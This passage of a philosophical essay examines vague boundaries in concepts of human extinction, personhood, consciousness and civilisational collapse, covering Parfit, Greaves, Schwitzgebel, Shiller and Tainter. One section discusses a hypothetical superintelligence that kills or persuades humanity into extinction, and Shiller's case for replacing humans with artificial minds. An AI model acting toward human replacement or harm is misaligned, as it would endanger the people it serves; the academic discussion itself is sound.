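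Marin and Beluffi's simulations also have no obvious point at which a crew becomes viable. No crew with fewer than 14 couples arrived, while about half did with 25 couples, 94 to 98 per cent with 34, and all with 49 (98 people). Someone who accepts even odds could call 50 people the minimum, and someone stricter than Marin and Beluffi could ask for more than 98, since a hundred successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation and several other genetic processes.

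Rules about births mattered as much as the size of the crew. When the program held women to an average of two children regardless of circumstances, a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. The crew of 98 succeeded because its members had more children whenever there was room on board.

A count of the living can also mislead when it is high. Swanson and Tayman calculate that if births stopped everywhere, 4.5 billion people would still be alive in 2064 and 480 million in 2104, thirty years before extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction, so humanity in 2064 would be doomed but not extinct. It is less clear whether humanity would be "over" in Finneron-Burns's sense, because these billions could still write symphonies even though, like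 her couple, they could not rebuild the population.

Falling below a minimum population does not make extinction certain either. A rule of thumb, described in an article in The Conversation on why a single breeding pair cannot save a species, calls for at least 50 effective breeders to avoid the harm done by inbreeding and 500 to preserve the ability to adapt. Flather and colleagues point out that these are goals for genetic diversity, with little direct connection to extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, puts the human minimum at 100 to 1,000 people but adds that a smaller group might still recover. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have high rates of several genetic diseases.

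Some conservationists have proposed a minimum population of 5,000 adults for every species. Flather and colleagues re-examined data on 102 vertebrate species from one of the main studies supporting this figure and found that the plausible range for the minimum did not include 5,000 for 60 per cent of them. The forecasters who count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain therefore need a different justification for that threshold.

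### Parfit's last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Schubert and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they asked about a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. The second war might therefore prevent almost all of civilised history.

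Parfit may seem to be saying that the last death matters more than all the others, which would require a sharp boundary between humanity's survival and its end. But his argument works without one. Today 1 per cent of the world's population is 80 million people. Let r be the chance that 80 million survivors would eventually rebuild, and let V be the value of the future that peace would bring and that successful rebuilding would restore. Leaving aside the deaths themselves:

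- the first war is worse than peace by (1 − r)V;
- the second war is worse than the first by rV.

The second difference is larger whenever r is above one half, but very much larger only if r is close to 1. At r = 0.9, it is nine times as large. Parfit's argument requires that 80 million survivors would have a very good chance of recovery and that zero would have none, but it does not depend on the chances for numbers in between.

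Rodriguez's estimates suggest that a population of 80 million would at least survive. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, far fewer than Parfit's last 1 per cent. Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 larger groups, with the same risk per group, it would be 45 per cent. Both figures assume that the groups' fates are independent, which a severe nuclear winter might prevent.

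Our ancestors may once have come close to extinction. *Did Our Human Ancestors Come Close to Extinction?* (Little, 2023) reports a genetic study which inferred that they lost 98.7 per cent of their population between 900,000 and 800,000 years ago, although other geneticists have questioned the inference.

Parfit's argument does not depend on a last death that does all the damage, because the expected loss can grow gradually. Suppose that the chance of survival falls from 70 to 30 per cent as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. Each of those 72,000 deaths then lowers the chance by about 1 in 180,000 on average. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people are at stake, each death reduces the expected number of future people by nearly 2.8 billion on average. A sorites argument that one more death can never turn a population that will recover into one that will not therefore fails,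 because it requires steps too small to matter and each of these deaths makes an enormous difference to the expected total.

Parfit also had reasons to distrust sharp steps in how much we care. In an appendix on personal identity, he criticised the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that we should care equally about any future person who is closely enough related to us. Parfit objected that, on a smooth spectrum of cases, our concern would suddenly drop when a few more cells were different. He then withdrew the objection, granting that this pattern of concern could be rational in practice for someone who found it more satisfying. Someone who cared fully about 5,000 survivors and hardly at all about 4,999 would need a similar justification.

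The chance of survival falls gradually because of luck and ignorance, but "rebuild" is vague, and what it requires depends on values. Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness. The other group cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. If the survivors' descendants multiplied into billions of contented farmers who never took up science again, the utilitarians would have recovered much of what they care about and the other group rather little. For the second group, r could be low even if survival were nearly certain, and then the greater difference would be between peace and the first war after all.

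### Frick's forest

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explains why humanity's survival matters without adding up happy lives. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. He bases this value on capacities he considers unique, including complex language, responsiveness to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups this view with Cohen's case for preserving existing valuable things.

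Frick doubts that survival of the species is enough. He imagines a series of human generations, each of which knows nothing of those before it and has to start from scratch. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Each generation could still be numerous, clever and happy, but it would lack a connection to the past. That connection too comes in degrees, since a generation might inherit ten books, a few songs, or only a rumour that there had been people before.

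Frick's view faces a challenge he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. If extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives, then trillions of people living all at once, followed by extinction, should be just as good as the same number spread over a million years. Frick wants a reason to make humanity last that is not also a reason to make it more numerous. He therefore says we can cherish, protect and respect a thing for its own sake without wanting more instances of it.

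Finneron-Burns asks what "it" refers to in Frick's remark. If he means humanity, there can be only one instance, because even people on separate planets would form a single humanity. So he must mean humans. But then we could respect the value of humans without creating any more, and humanity would die out within a lifetime. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She thinks his remark suits something like the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can keep for future visitors without building another, but that humanity is more like a forest. A person who loves a forest need not want more forests, but does have to plant new trees as the old ones die.

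The objection shows that Frick switches between "humans" and "humanity", but he can reply using the forest analogy. A forest's need for trees gives a forester a reason to plant some, but not to plant as many as possible. Similarly, Frick can say that we should have enough children to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns points out that he would then need a critical mass of people, and asks how many trees make a forest. Nobody knows, but foresters can replant without knowing the number. The vagueness would matter only if people wanted to let the population shrink as far as it safely could, since they would then have to decide how few people could still make up humanity.

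### Extinct, with eight billion alive

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. This definition gives the verdicts she wants in all three of her cases. It also means that humanity would end if computer copies of human minds, or other artificial minds, replaced us, even if they did everything we can do. She includes bodies because, following Williams, she thinks kinship with our own species matters to us. Frick's forgetful generations are harder to classify, because she cites them as evidence that humanity is more than a supply of people, yet they meet her definition if each generation invents its own culture and flourishes.

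Under Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity could be extinct while billions of people were alive but living badly. If a world government made everyone wretched, humanity would be extinct, and if people overthrew that government ten years later, humanity would return from extinction. Finneron-Burns could avoid this by requiring the loss to be permanent, but then people living under the regime could not tell whether humanity was extinct. And if the loss was permanent and the government later killed everyone, the killings would not cause humanity's extinction, because humanity would already be extinct.

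She would not excuse the killing. Her earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), takes a contractualist view, which judges acts by whether we could justify them to each person affected. It concludes that extinction can be wrong because it brings existing people pain, death and psychological trauma, but not because it prevents future lives or ends civilisation. So even on her view, calling something the end of humanity does not settle whether anyone has done wrong.

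There is a case for including values in the meaning of "humanity". Finneron-Burns is right that many people who fear extinction mainly fear the loss of reason, culture and happiness, and that the survival of a few *Homo sapiens* would hardly console them. She cites Bostrom, who holds that it would be an existential catastrophe if only a small population survived, living in misery. But because Bostrom uses the term "existential catastrophe", he can count this outcome as a disaster without calling those people extinct.

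Unless survival without flourishing has its own term, a disagreement about values can look like a disagreement about facts. Suppose that two forecasters both put the chance of everyone dying this century at 1 per cent and the chance of a permanent, miserable tyranny at 4 per cent. If only one of them counts the tyranny as extinction, that forecaster will report a 5 per cent risk of extinction and the other 1 per cent, and a reader would assume that they expect different futures. The philosopher David Benatar argues that even the best human lives are very bad. If he is right, perhaps nobody flourishes, and humanity might already be extinct on Finneron-Burns's definition.

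The value-free term "terminal extinction", which Torres used again in an article for Salon (2023), avoids this. Benatar and an optimist can agree that terminal extinction has not occurred and still argue about whether it would be bad.

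## Personhood and moral status as the boundary

Terminal extinction leaves open whether a successor could supply whatever was worth keeping. Many philosophers therefore want to define catastrophe by moral standing rather than species, so that it occurs only if the world loses its beings with the right standing. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's plausibly do. Personhood is more demanding, and philosophers usually tie it to capacities such as reason, self-awareness or moral agency.

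### Greaves's route from the species to sentient life

Greaves arrives at a moral boundary by correcting a definition based on species, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She first adds the word "premature", since humanity must end eventually.

Greaves then replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". Our descendants might evolve into a different species, as in the million-year case, or other beings, such as genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligences, or a competitor with useful mutations, might replace us as the dominant species on Earth. Greaves thinks that neither need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that our successors have the two properties that make humans special. One is sentience, since humans seem to have a greater capacity for well-being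 than most other animals. The other is intelligence, which has allowed us to develop technology and raise our numbers and standard of living, and may one day allow us to settle other planets. Because this condition doesn't cover how the successors came to power, murderous ones like those in Torres's Bad Extinction might meet it.

"On Earth" has to go too, because people might settle other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable, and live just as well there. But if the definition mentioned no place at all, the survival of unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy would stop our extinction from counting. Greaves deals with both cases by writing "Earth-originating". An existential catastrophe is now the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. (She later moves to definitions in terms of lost value, because people can suffer a comparable disaster without dying out.)

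The new words also have borderline cases. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Bostrom imagines that humanity dies out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. He holds that the fate of that species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. But the species would be Earth-originating, intelligent and presumably sentient. If it appeared a thousand years after the last human died, someone might say that such life had only paused. After fifty million years, "extinct" seems the better word, but there is no particular year at which the pause would become an extinction.

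### Moral agents and comparable moral status

Ord stipulates that "humanity" includes any new moral agents we give rise to, so his test is whether a successor can act on moral reasons, whereas Greaves's is partly about what it can feel. He puts humanity at the centre of his definition because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He thinks other animals matter too, since they can suffer and flourish, but if humans fail, he sees nobody else who could work out what is best and try to bring it about.

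"Give rise to" is vague as well. We clearly give rise to our children and to any machine we design. It is less clear whether we would give rise to moral agents who evolved on another planet two billion years after one of our space probes accidentally carried bacteria there. Convergence Analysis considers dropping the link to us and defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of the universe's potential for value. But then whether our extinction was a catastrophe could depend on whether aliens existed and how they lived. Convergence Analysis prefers to keep the link, and accepts the odd result that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad, since unrelated moral agents might make good use of our part of the universe.

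Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, refer to moral status directly. They use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including descendants that are not biological. Conscious computer programs could plausibly qualify, they think, and this makes an enormous difference to the number of future lives. Their figures come from work by Toby Newberry:

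| Where civilisation lives | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

In the largest of these futures, digital minds increase the total a billionfold. But the word "comparable" in the definition has no sharp boundary. A mind whose interests counted for half as much as ours would be a borderline case, so if a galaxy's history held 10⁴⁵ such minds and nobody else, the definition would allow a count of either 10⁴⁵ humans or none.

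### A successor that feels nothing

To say which successors have comparable status, we need to know what gives humans theirs. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams quotes Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse, who say that killing a human is usually more serious than killing another animal because of our rationality, self-awareness, moral sense and autonomy. Singer also endorses Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings who can see themselves as continuing over time. On many views, sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough for moral status. It is not enough for personhood, since a mouse, for example, can suffer without having any idea of its own future.

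The capacities on Singer and Kuhse's list come in degrees. Children become rational gradually, and dementia can erode a person's sense of their own past and future over ten years. Tooley calls someone whose dementia has advanced far enough an "ex-person", but nobody could name the day the term began to apply.

A being can also have some of these capacities without the others. Suppose a virus makes everyone infertile, and the last generation builds machines to inherit the Earth. The machines prove theorems, keep promises, argue about justice, remember what they did last year and plan for the next. But they have no experiences, so nothing feels good or bad to them.

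These machines can reason but are not sentient. They have self-awareness if that means keeping track of oneself over time, but not if it means experiencing oneself. They are moral agents if understanding moral arguments and acting on them is enough, though some people would say that a moral agent must be able to feel sympathy or guilt. On Greaves's extinction-based definition, an existential catastrophe happens when the last human dies, whereas Ord could say that humanity is carrying on. Greaves and MacAskill's wording can't be applied to this case without a theory of moral status. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would accept the machines as heirs, because they require our successors to be sentient or rational, not necessarily both. They suggest that even successors without consciousness could keep human knowledge for any aliens who arrived later.

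Greaves says in a footnote that a takeover by insentient machines need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines go on to create billions of beings who live very well. More fundamentally, she wants a long future with many beings whose lives go well. Her extinction-based definition doesn't quite fit this aim. If the machines' creations were blissful but no more intelligent than rabbits, intelligent and sentient life would never have returned, so a future full of happiness would count as a catastrophe under her definition.

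### Can sentience have borderline cases?

The machines in this example plainly feel nothing, but real successors might be harder to classify. To be sentient, a being must be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that some beings are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. He begins with the four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates the conscious from the rest, or there are borderline cases. Few people believe nothing is conscious. Panpsychists believe everything is, down to the electron, but most of them still have to say which collections of electrons have minds of their own. So almost everyone must choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

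Schwitzgebel rejects a sharp line mainly because most scientific theories explain consciousness in terms of something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its contents widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. The theory gives no reason to think that one extra neural connection would make an unconscious state conscious.

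Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness arrives suddenly, as water freezes. Many properties of water change together when it freezes, but he finds no such general leap as people wake up, come round from an anaesthetic or develop in the womb, or between simpler animals and more complex ones. If consciousness leapt while everything else changed slowly, it would seem to have hardly any effect on what we do. The line might instead separate no consciousness from a minute amount, but then some creature should have the minimum. A lizard is a poor candidate because it has complex vision, and if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails, so the search for something minimally conscious soon leads towards thermostats and panpsychism.

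The philosopher Michael Tye takes the opposite view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he thinks borderline cases of consciousness make no sense. We can easily picture a man who is neither bald nor not bald, but if we try to imagine a snail that only sort of has experiences, we imagine either a faint experience, which is still an experience, or none at all.

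Schwitzgebel grants that this is highly intuitive, but replies that the demand cannot be met, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything. This resembles looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only the clearly bald.

Michael Antony has a better argument for a sharp line. We can order people by how much hair they have to find borderline cases of baldness, but he says the concept of consciousness gives us no similar feature to order cases by. Features such as having a point of view already imply consciousness, and features of the brain come from disputed theories, not from the concept. Schwitzgebel answers that we may have only a partial grasp of the concept, much as people in 1500 could pick out gold without understanding what made it gold. This seems right, since a gap in a concept is weak evidence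 about nature, but it does not show that borderline cases of consciousness exist. For that, Schwitzgebel relies on his argument about graded brain processes.

That argument assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary physical or functional processes, an assumption Tye rejects. Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* explains why he thinks consciousness cannot be any of the plausible physical candidates: they all have borderline cases, and consciousness has none. He concludes that a basic form of consciousness exists in the fundamental constituents of matter, and that complex systems inherit consciousness when they meet certain functional and representational conditions.

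But such conditions presumably come in degrees too. On Schwitzgebel's reading of Tye's 2021 book, it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right kind of organisation, and therefore whether it is conscious. An electron would then have a definite status, while a lizard or a robot might not. Schwitzgebel admits that someone who is more certain of the sharp line than of any scientific theory can still side with Tye. But borderline cases are hard to avoid for anyone who thinks consciousness depends on how a brain or machine works.

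Artificial minds could make such cases common. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that engineers have no compelling reason to build a workspace that shares information with either every part of a system or none. If it shared some information with some parts, the system might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. If such systems replaced us, even someone who knew the correct theory of consciousness couldn't use Greaves's definition to determine whether intelligent, sentient life had ended.

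### From a living person to a mind with no human original

Imagine that surgeons replace a woman's brain with electronic parts, 1 per cent at a time. Each part does exactly what the old tissue did, so she behaves as before. After the hundredth operation, technicians copy the brain's pattern onto a computer and dispose of the body. Later, engineers design a program with the same abilities from scratch.

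| Stage | Member of *Homo sapiens*? | Reason, self-awareness, moral agency? | Sentient? | Link with us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living woman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human parents |
| 1 per cent replaced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human parents |
| 50 per cent replaced | Probably, by her body and genome | Yes, judged by what she can do | Disputed, perhaps borderline | Human parents |
| 100 per cent replaced | Unclear | Yes, on the same basis | Disputed | She is the same woman or a replica |
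| Full upload | No, since it has no body or genome | Yes, but copies make it unclear how many selves there are | Disputed | A copy of a human mind |
| Designed mind | No | Yes, if the designers succeed | Disputed | Human designers |

Membership of the human species ends somewhere between a person whose brain is half electronic and an uploaded mind, but biologists have not needed a rule for such cases. Finneron-Burns would exclude at least the uploaded mind, because she makes human bodies part of the definition of humanity.

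Reason, self-awareness and moral agency survive the operations, because the parts are assumed to work perfectly. They could still be lost afterwards if the designed mind is expensive to run and its owners remove one small ability a day until only a calculator remains. Moral agency might disappear long before reason, but neither would do so on a particular day.

People disagree about whether the woman would lose sentience at all. She keeps it throughout if consciousness depends only on how the parts work together, but if it depends on living tissue, she loses it along the way while still insisting that she feels fine. David Chalmers used a similar series in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to argue for the functional view. He thought it implausible that a person's experience would vanish suddenly, or that it would slowly fade while the person sincerely described it as vivid.

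So far, we are uncertain mostly because we lack a correct theory of consciousness. But suppose we learned that a brain with at least 70 per cent living tissue is clearly conscious, one with 40 per cent or less is clearly not, and anything in between is borderline. The woman would then be a borderline case for about thirty operations. If everyone had one operation a year, people would still behave normally, but for about thirty years nobody could say whether sentient human life had ended.

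Schwitzgebel also discusses David Papineau's suggestion that the meaning of "conscious" may leave open whether it refers to a kind of brain state or to the function that state performs, because the two always go together in living people. A person with a silicon brain would have the function without the brain state. Papineau compares this to a people who had a word for whale oil before traders brought them a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Their earlier usage didn't determine whether the word applied to the new product. If he is right, no experiment could settle whether the woman is conscious after the hundredth operation. Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is unclear in this way, but his own argument doesn't depend on it.

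Even the number of persons can become unclear at the upload stage. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind spread over many bodies that is neither definitely one person nor definitely many. The example is modelled on a mind in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. If a thousand linked uploads were the only survivors of a disaster, a forecaster with a threshold of a hundred surviving people might be unable to tell whether the uploads met it.

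Designed minds raise the question of what counts as a descendant. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, applies the word "offspring" to constructed beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities, and argues that making them could give our lives more meaning. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a machine that destroyed us could be a "super-successor", because humans had originally made and educated it. On such a broad reading, a definition that includes our descendants could also include a machine that destroyed us.

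### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

If moral status is what matters, and artificial beings could have it, then perhaps we should prefer them to ourselves. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), defends this conclusion. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait we like, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

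1. It is wrong to benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist.
2. No clear moral difference separates this from refusing to benefit them greatly at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.
3. So we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little.
4. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently.
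5. Humanity could make way for them in relative comfort.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction in order to make room for them.

Shiller defends the second step by pointing out that many of our choices change which people will be born, so we can hardly make particular people in the distant future worse off than they would have been. A duty not to lower future well-being must then mean a duty not to choose a future with less of it, which looks much like a duty to choose the future with more. Almost every long-term policy also does some harm, so if only harms counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

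Shiller rules out replacing humans through force or suicide. People might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or only a good and decent thing to do.

He considers three objections. The first is that our flaws make life deeper and more meaningful. He replies that designers could include whichever flaws improve a life, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right ones. The second is that we should improve ourselves instead. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans are valuable for the diversity they add. He replies that we could make even more varied artificial creatures and keep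 a token number of humans in small communities.

This last reply changes the conclusion. If those communities lasted, *Homo sapiens* would survive, yet nearly everything Shiller wants would have happened. His argument is about which beings should receive most of the Earth's resources, and engineered extinction is only one way to reallocate them.

Shiller says that sceptics can deny that we could make artificial minds or know that we had made them, hold that humans have an irreplaceable value, or deny that we owe much to future generations. Borderline consciousness strengthens the doubt about artificial minds, because if the new creatures were neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, there might be no fact about whether their lives were better than ours, or whether anything could be good or bad for them at all. Replacing eight billion clearly conscious people with them would be reckless,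 even if we knew exactly how they worked.

### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species is a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Williams rejects the comparison. He observes that when racists had to justify themselves, they usually added false claims about the abilities or character of the people they excluded. "It's a human being", however, works as a reason on its own. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

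Williams also asks those who prefer personhood as the boundary to justify why self-awareness should matter morally if being human does not. They might say that we value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. Or they might say that the universe is simply better if it contains self-aware creatures, but that requires the neutral standpoint that Williams says we lack. He claims only that human beings matter more to us, and he thinks this is enough to give us reasons.

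A utilitarian can answer that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, even if there is no neutral standpoint. Singer and others correct for partiality by imagining an ideal observer who takes in all suffering equally. Williams doubts that we could be guided by this observer and remain sane, because anyone who felt every creature's pain as vividly as their own, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. This is a good objection to using the observer as a model for everyday feeling, but it is less effective against Shiller, who asks only that we compare how well different lives would go.

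*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams and considers Julian Savulescu's complaints that Williams underestimates how much favouring our species resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Everyone in Williams's story knows which side is human, because his benevolent aliens clearly are not. The charge of arbitrariness is most troubling in the replacement series, where a woman with a half-electronic brain might belong to both sides or neither.

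Williams compares loyalty to the species with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, and people can be loyal to such groups even when their boundaries are vague. People could stay loyal to a grandmother whose mind had been uploaded to a computer and still refuse to hand over the Earth to machines that nobody had ever known. Williams's argument gives us a reason to resist replacement by strangers, but it doesn't settle exactly who counts as a stranger.

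### Extinction by artificial superintelligence

Torres tests ethical views with a scenario in which an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, kills everyone on Earth, though Torres is sceptical of predictions that this will happen. On a minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if humanity once had members and later has none. Bostrom's definition of humanity includes the machine, so human extinction has not occurred, much as in Bad Extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's wording has the same result if the machine is our descendant and has at least our moral status. Torres remarks that the killing would then be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

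To judge how bad extinction would be, Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. "Further-loss views" hold that the state is also bad, for example because no more happy people, art or science would exist. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than our continued existence, though most condemn violent ways of reaching it.

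The three views also differ about a peaceful version, in which the superintelligence uses sound arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children and humanity fades away over 120 years. If the machine is not a worthy successor, the verdicts are as follows:

| View | The machine kills everyone | The machine persuades people not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
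| Further-loss | Very bad, often mainly because of the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it is happening, but the result is an improvement | Good, for most pro-extinctionists |

The machine's own moral status matters most on further-loss views. If it can enjoy life, make art and act on moral reasons, the future may still contain much of what we would have contributed. If it can do none of these things, all of that is lost. If it is a borderline case of sentience or moral agency, the size of the loss may be indeterminate too. Pro-extinctionists who want an end to suffering also need to know whether the machine can suffer, whereas those who object to our effect on the environment would care more about the machine's effect on it.

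Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view, can condemn the killings without deciding what the machine is, because the eight billion victims are clearly people who suffer and die. But gradual replacement would be difficult for this view too. If everyone went through the hundred operations willingly and without pain, an equivalence theorist would have to decide whether anybody had died.

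## "Civilisation", its collapse and its recovery

Suppose a nuclear war left 100 million survivors. They would count as human under every species concept and as persons under every test, yet many people would say that civilisation had ended. Whether that is true depends on what a civilisation is, which archaeologists have never agreed on.

### What archaeologists have meant by civilisation

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe gave the best-known list of traits in *The Urban Revolution* (1950). He named ten that set the first cities apart from earlier villages: large and dense settlements, full-time specialists, a surplus collected by a temple or king, monumental buildings, a ruling class, writing, exact sciences such as astronomy, sophisticated art styles, long-distance trade, and a state based on residence instead of kinship.

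Some societies have most of these traits and lack others. The Inca ran an empire of perhaps ten million people with roads, taxes and officials, but kept their records on knotted cords. Çatalhöyük, in modern Turkey, housed several thousand people about nine thousand years ago, and excavators have found no palace there and no clear sign of a ruling class. If a civilisation needs all ten traits, the Inca probably don't qualify, though hardly anyone would deny that they were a civilisation. If any eight are enough, 56 combinations qualify, and if any six are enough, 386 do. The list doesn't specify how many traits are needed, or whether writing should count for more than art. The individual traits are vague too, since we would have to decide how many people make a city and whether knotted cords are a kind of writing.

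In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter used a scale of social complexity instead of a list. A society's complexity depends on how many different parts and roles it has and how it organises them. He contrasted hunter-gatherer bands, which have a few dozen distinct social roles, with industrial societies, which may have more than a million. Complexity takes continual work and energy to maintain. *Mapping out collapse research* gives the example of sewers, which a city must keep monitoring, repairing and extending. Societies also use their most accessible energy first, so the energy for this upkeep becomes harder to get. On Tainter's theory, a society collapses when it can no longer sustain its complexity. The scale makes societies easier to compare, but it has no point at which civilisation begins.

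"Civilisation" is also a term of praise, which European empires used to justify ruling people they called savages. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, objects in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the word flatters the early kingdoms and empires, which relied on war and slavery. He calls them "Goliaths" instead, meaning hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. He argues that many ordinary people were healthier after such states fell. Tainter also thought collapse frightens us more than it should. *Fragile, impermanent things* quotes his remark that the political forms we know best are "an oddity of history".

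Kemp's new term, "Goliath", has its own bias, since hardly anyone would regret the fall of something with that name. But he is right that we cannot assume a collapse is a disaster for most of the people who live through it. He still fears a global collapse today, because states have nuclear weapons and few people in rich countries could grow their own food.

### Five definitions of collapse

Tainter defined collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". He counted a loss as rapid if it happened within a few decades, and classed slower losses as decline. His definition applies to a single society, whereas people who study long-term risk are mostly interested in the whole world.

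Rodriguez gives the most precise definition of collapse. Civilisation collapses when approximately all of the world's critical systems are down at the same time for over six months. These systems are industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government, and a system is down when it produces little or none of its usual output. Her definition has no threshold for deaths. If a pandemic killed half the world's population without damaging any infrastructure, she expects that at least some regions would keep their systems running, so civilisation would not have collapsed.

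The philosopher William MacAskill instead defines civilisation's collapse as society losing the ability to create most industrial and post-industrial technology, according to a summary of his book *What We Owe the Future* by the video channel A Happier World. The EA Forum's reference entry on collapse gives a broader definition, which requires a drastic and extended fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world.

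In The Wire Science's *Climate Crisis*, the philosophers Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo define collapse as losing the ability to maintain essential functions of government, such as security, the rule of law and supplies of food and water. They distinguish three grades. In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world mostly adapts. In a "broken world", many cities and some countries have collapsed, and those that survive suffer constant shortages. In a global collapse, people have virtually abandoned every large city, no functioning states remain and the world's population has fallen significantly.

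These differences can make writers seem to disagree about climate change when they may not. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill's opinion that even seven to ten degrees of warming would be unlikely to lead directly to civilisational collapse, although it would do enormous harm in the tropics. Steel and his colleagues mention the Syrian civil war as a suggested case of climate collapse that has already happened. Both could be right, because MacAskill uses "collapse" to mean a worldwide loss of industry, while Steel and his colleagues include the failure of a single state.

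Tainter might doubt that a collapse could stay local for long. In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick explains that Tainter thinks interdependent complex societies now cover the planet, so a country that let its economy shrink would risk domination by another. If this happened, its people would get a new government, and we might call the event a conquest.

The fall of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century and a hypothetical pandemic show how far the definitions differ. The pandemic kills 60 per cent of people in every country. Power, water, transport, telecommunications, industrial farming and government almost stop everywhere for eight months, though most survivors stay in the cities. The survivors then restart the undamaged equipment, and two years later 3.2 billion people live in working states with working factories.

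| Definition | Western Rome | The pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Yes | Probably, though he sets no minimum duration |
| Rodriguez | No, since much of the world was unaffected | Yes, because the systems are down for more than six months |
| MacAskill | No, since there was no industry to lose | Unclear, because production stops but the survivors still know how to restart it |
| EA Forum | No, since it was not worldwide | Yes, because the population will take generations to regrow |
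| Steel and colleagues | Local collapse, though some of the new kingdoms kept Roman law | Government fails everywhere, but the cities are not abandoned, so no grade fits |

Rome is the standard example of a collapse, but three of the five definitions exclude it, so people who use one of those three should be careful about using Rome to estimate how likely a modern collapse is. The pandemic is the worst disaster in history by any measure, but whether it is a collapse on MacAskill's definition depends on whether people still have an ability while they cannot use it. If the survivors had restarted everything after five months instead of eight, the pandemic would no longer count as a collapse on Rodriguez's definition, though about as many people would have died.

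### One cut-off in a simulated history

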